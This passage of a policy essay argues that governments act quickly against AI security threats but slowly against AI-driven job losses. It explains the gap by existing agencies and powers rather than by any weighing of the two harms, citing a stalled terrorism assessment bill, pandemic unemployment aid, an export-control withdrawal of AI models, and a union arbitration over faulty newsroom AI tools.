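One explanation for this pattern is that security threats have clear culprits, agencies already exist to deal with them, and hardly anyone lobbies on behalf of terrorists. By contrast, an insurer that replaces its clerks with AI has broken no law, no agency is responsible for stopping it, and most employers would fight a rule against it. Garekar adds that these job losses are spread out, unlike factory closures, and that technology companies are major political donors.

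The terrorism assessment bill doesn't fit this explanation well. Terrorists are obvious culprits, the Department of Homeland Security would do the work, and the bill restricts nobody's use of AI. The House passed it by voice vote, but more than a year later it is still not law. So those three conditions aren't enough to get even a cheap, uncontroversial bill enacted.

Governments can act without identifying a culprit. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the bill. Governments can also act on security when a measure has well-organised opponents. Opponents of the June order got its access period cut by two-thirds, but they couldn't prevent the withdrawal of Anthropic's models ten days later.

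Officials used export controls for the withdrawal and state unemployment offices for the 2020 benefits. Both systems already existed, and in both cases officials thought the problem couldn't wait. Neither condition holds for the assessment bill. Security agencies have more existing powers to use against AI companies, which is probably why they moved first. Their moving first doesn't show that governments have compared the two harms and found terrorism worse.

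Existing powers can also protect workers from AI without a new law. In May 2026, journalists used union arbitration to force Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools that had produced reports full of errors without editorial review. But the case was more about bad reporting than lost jobs, and most office workers have no union to bring such a case.

If this account is right, governments would probably respond quickly to an abrupt rise in unemployment, because claims would surge and the offices that pay benefits are already open. They would not respond quickly to a slow decline in hiring, because most of the graduates it affects can't claim unemployment insurance, so there would be no surge in claims.
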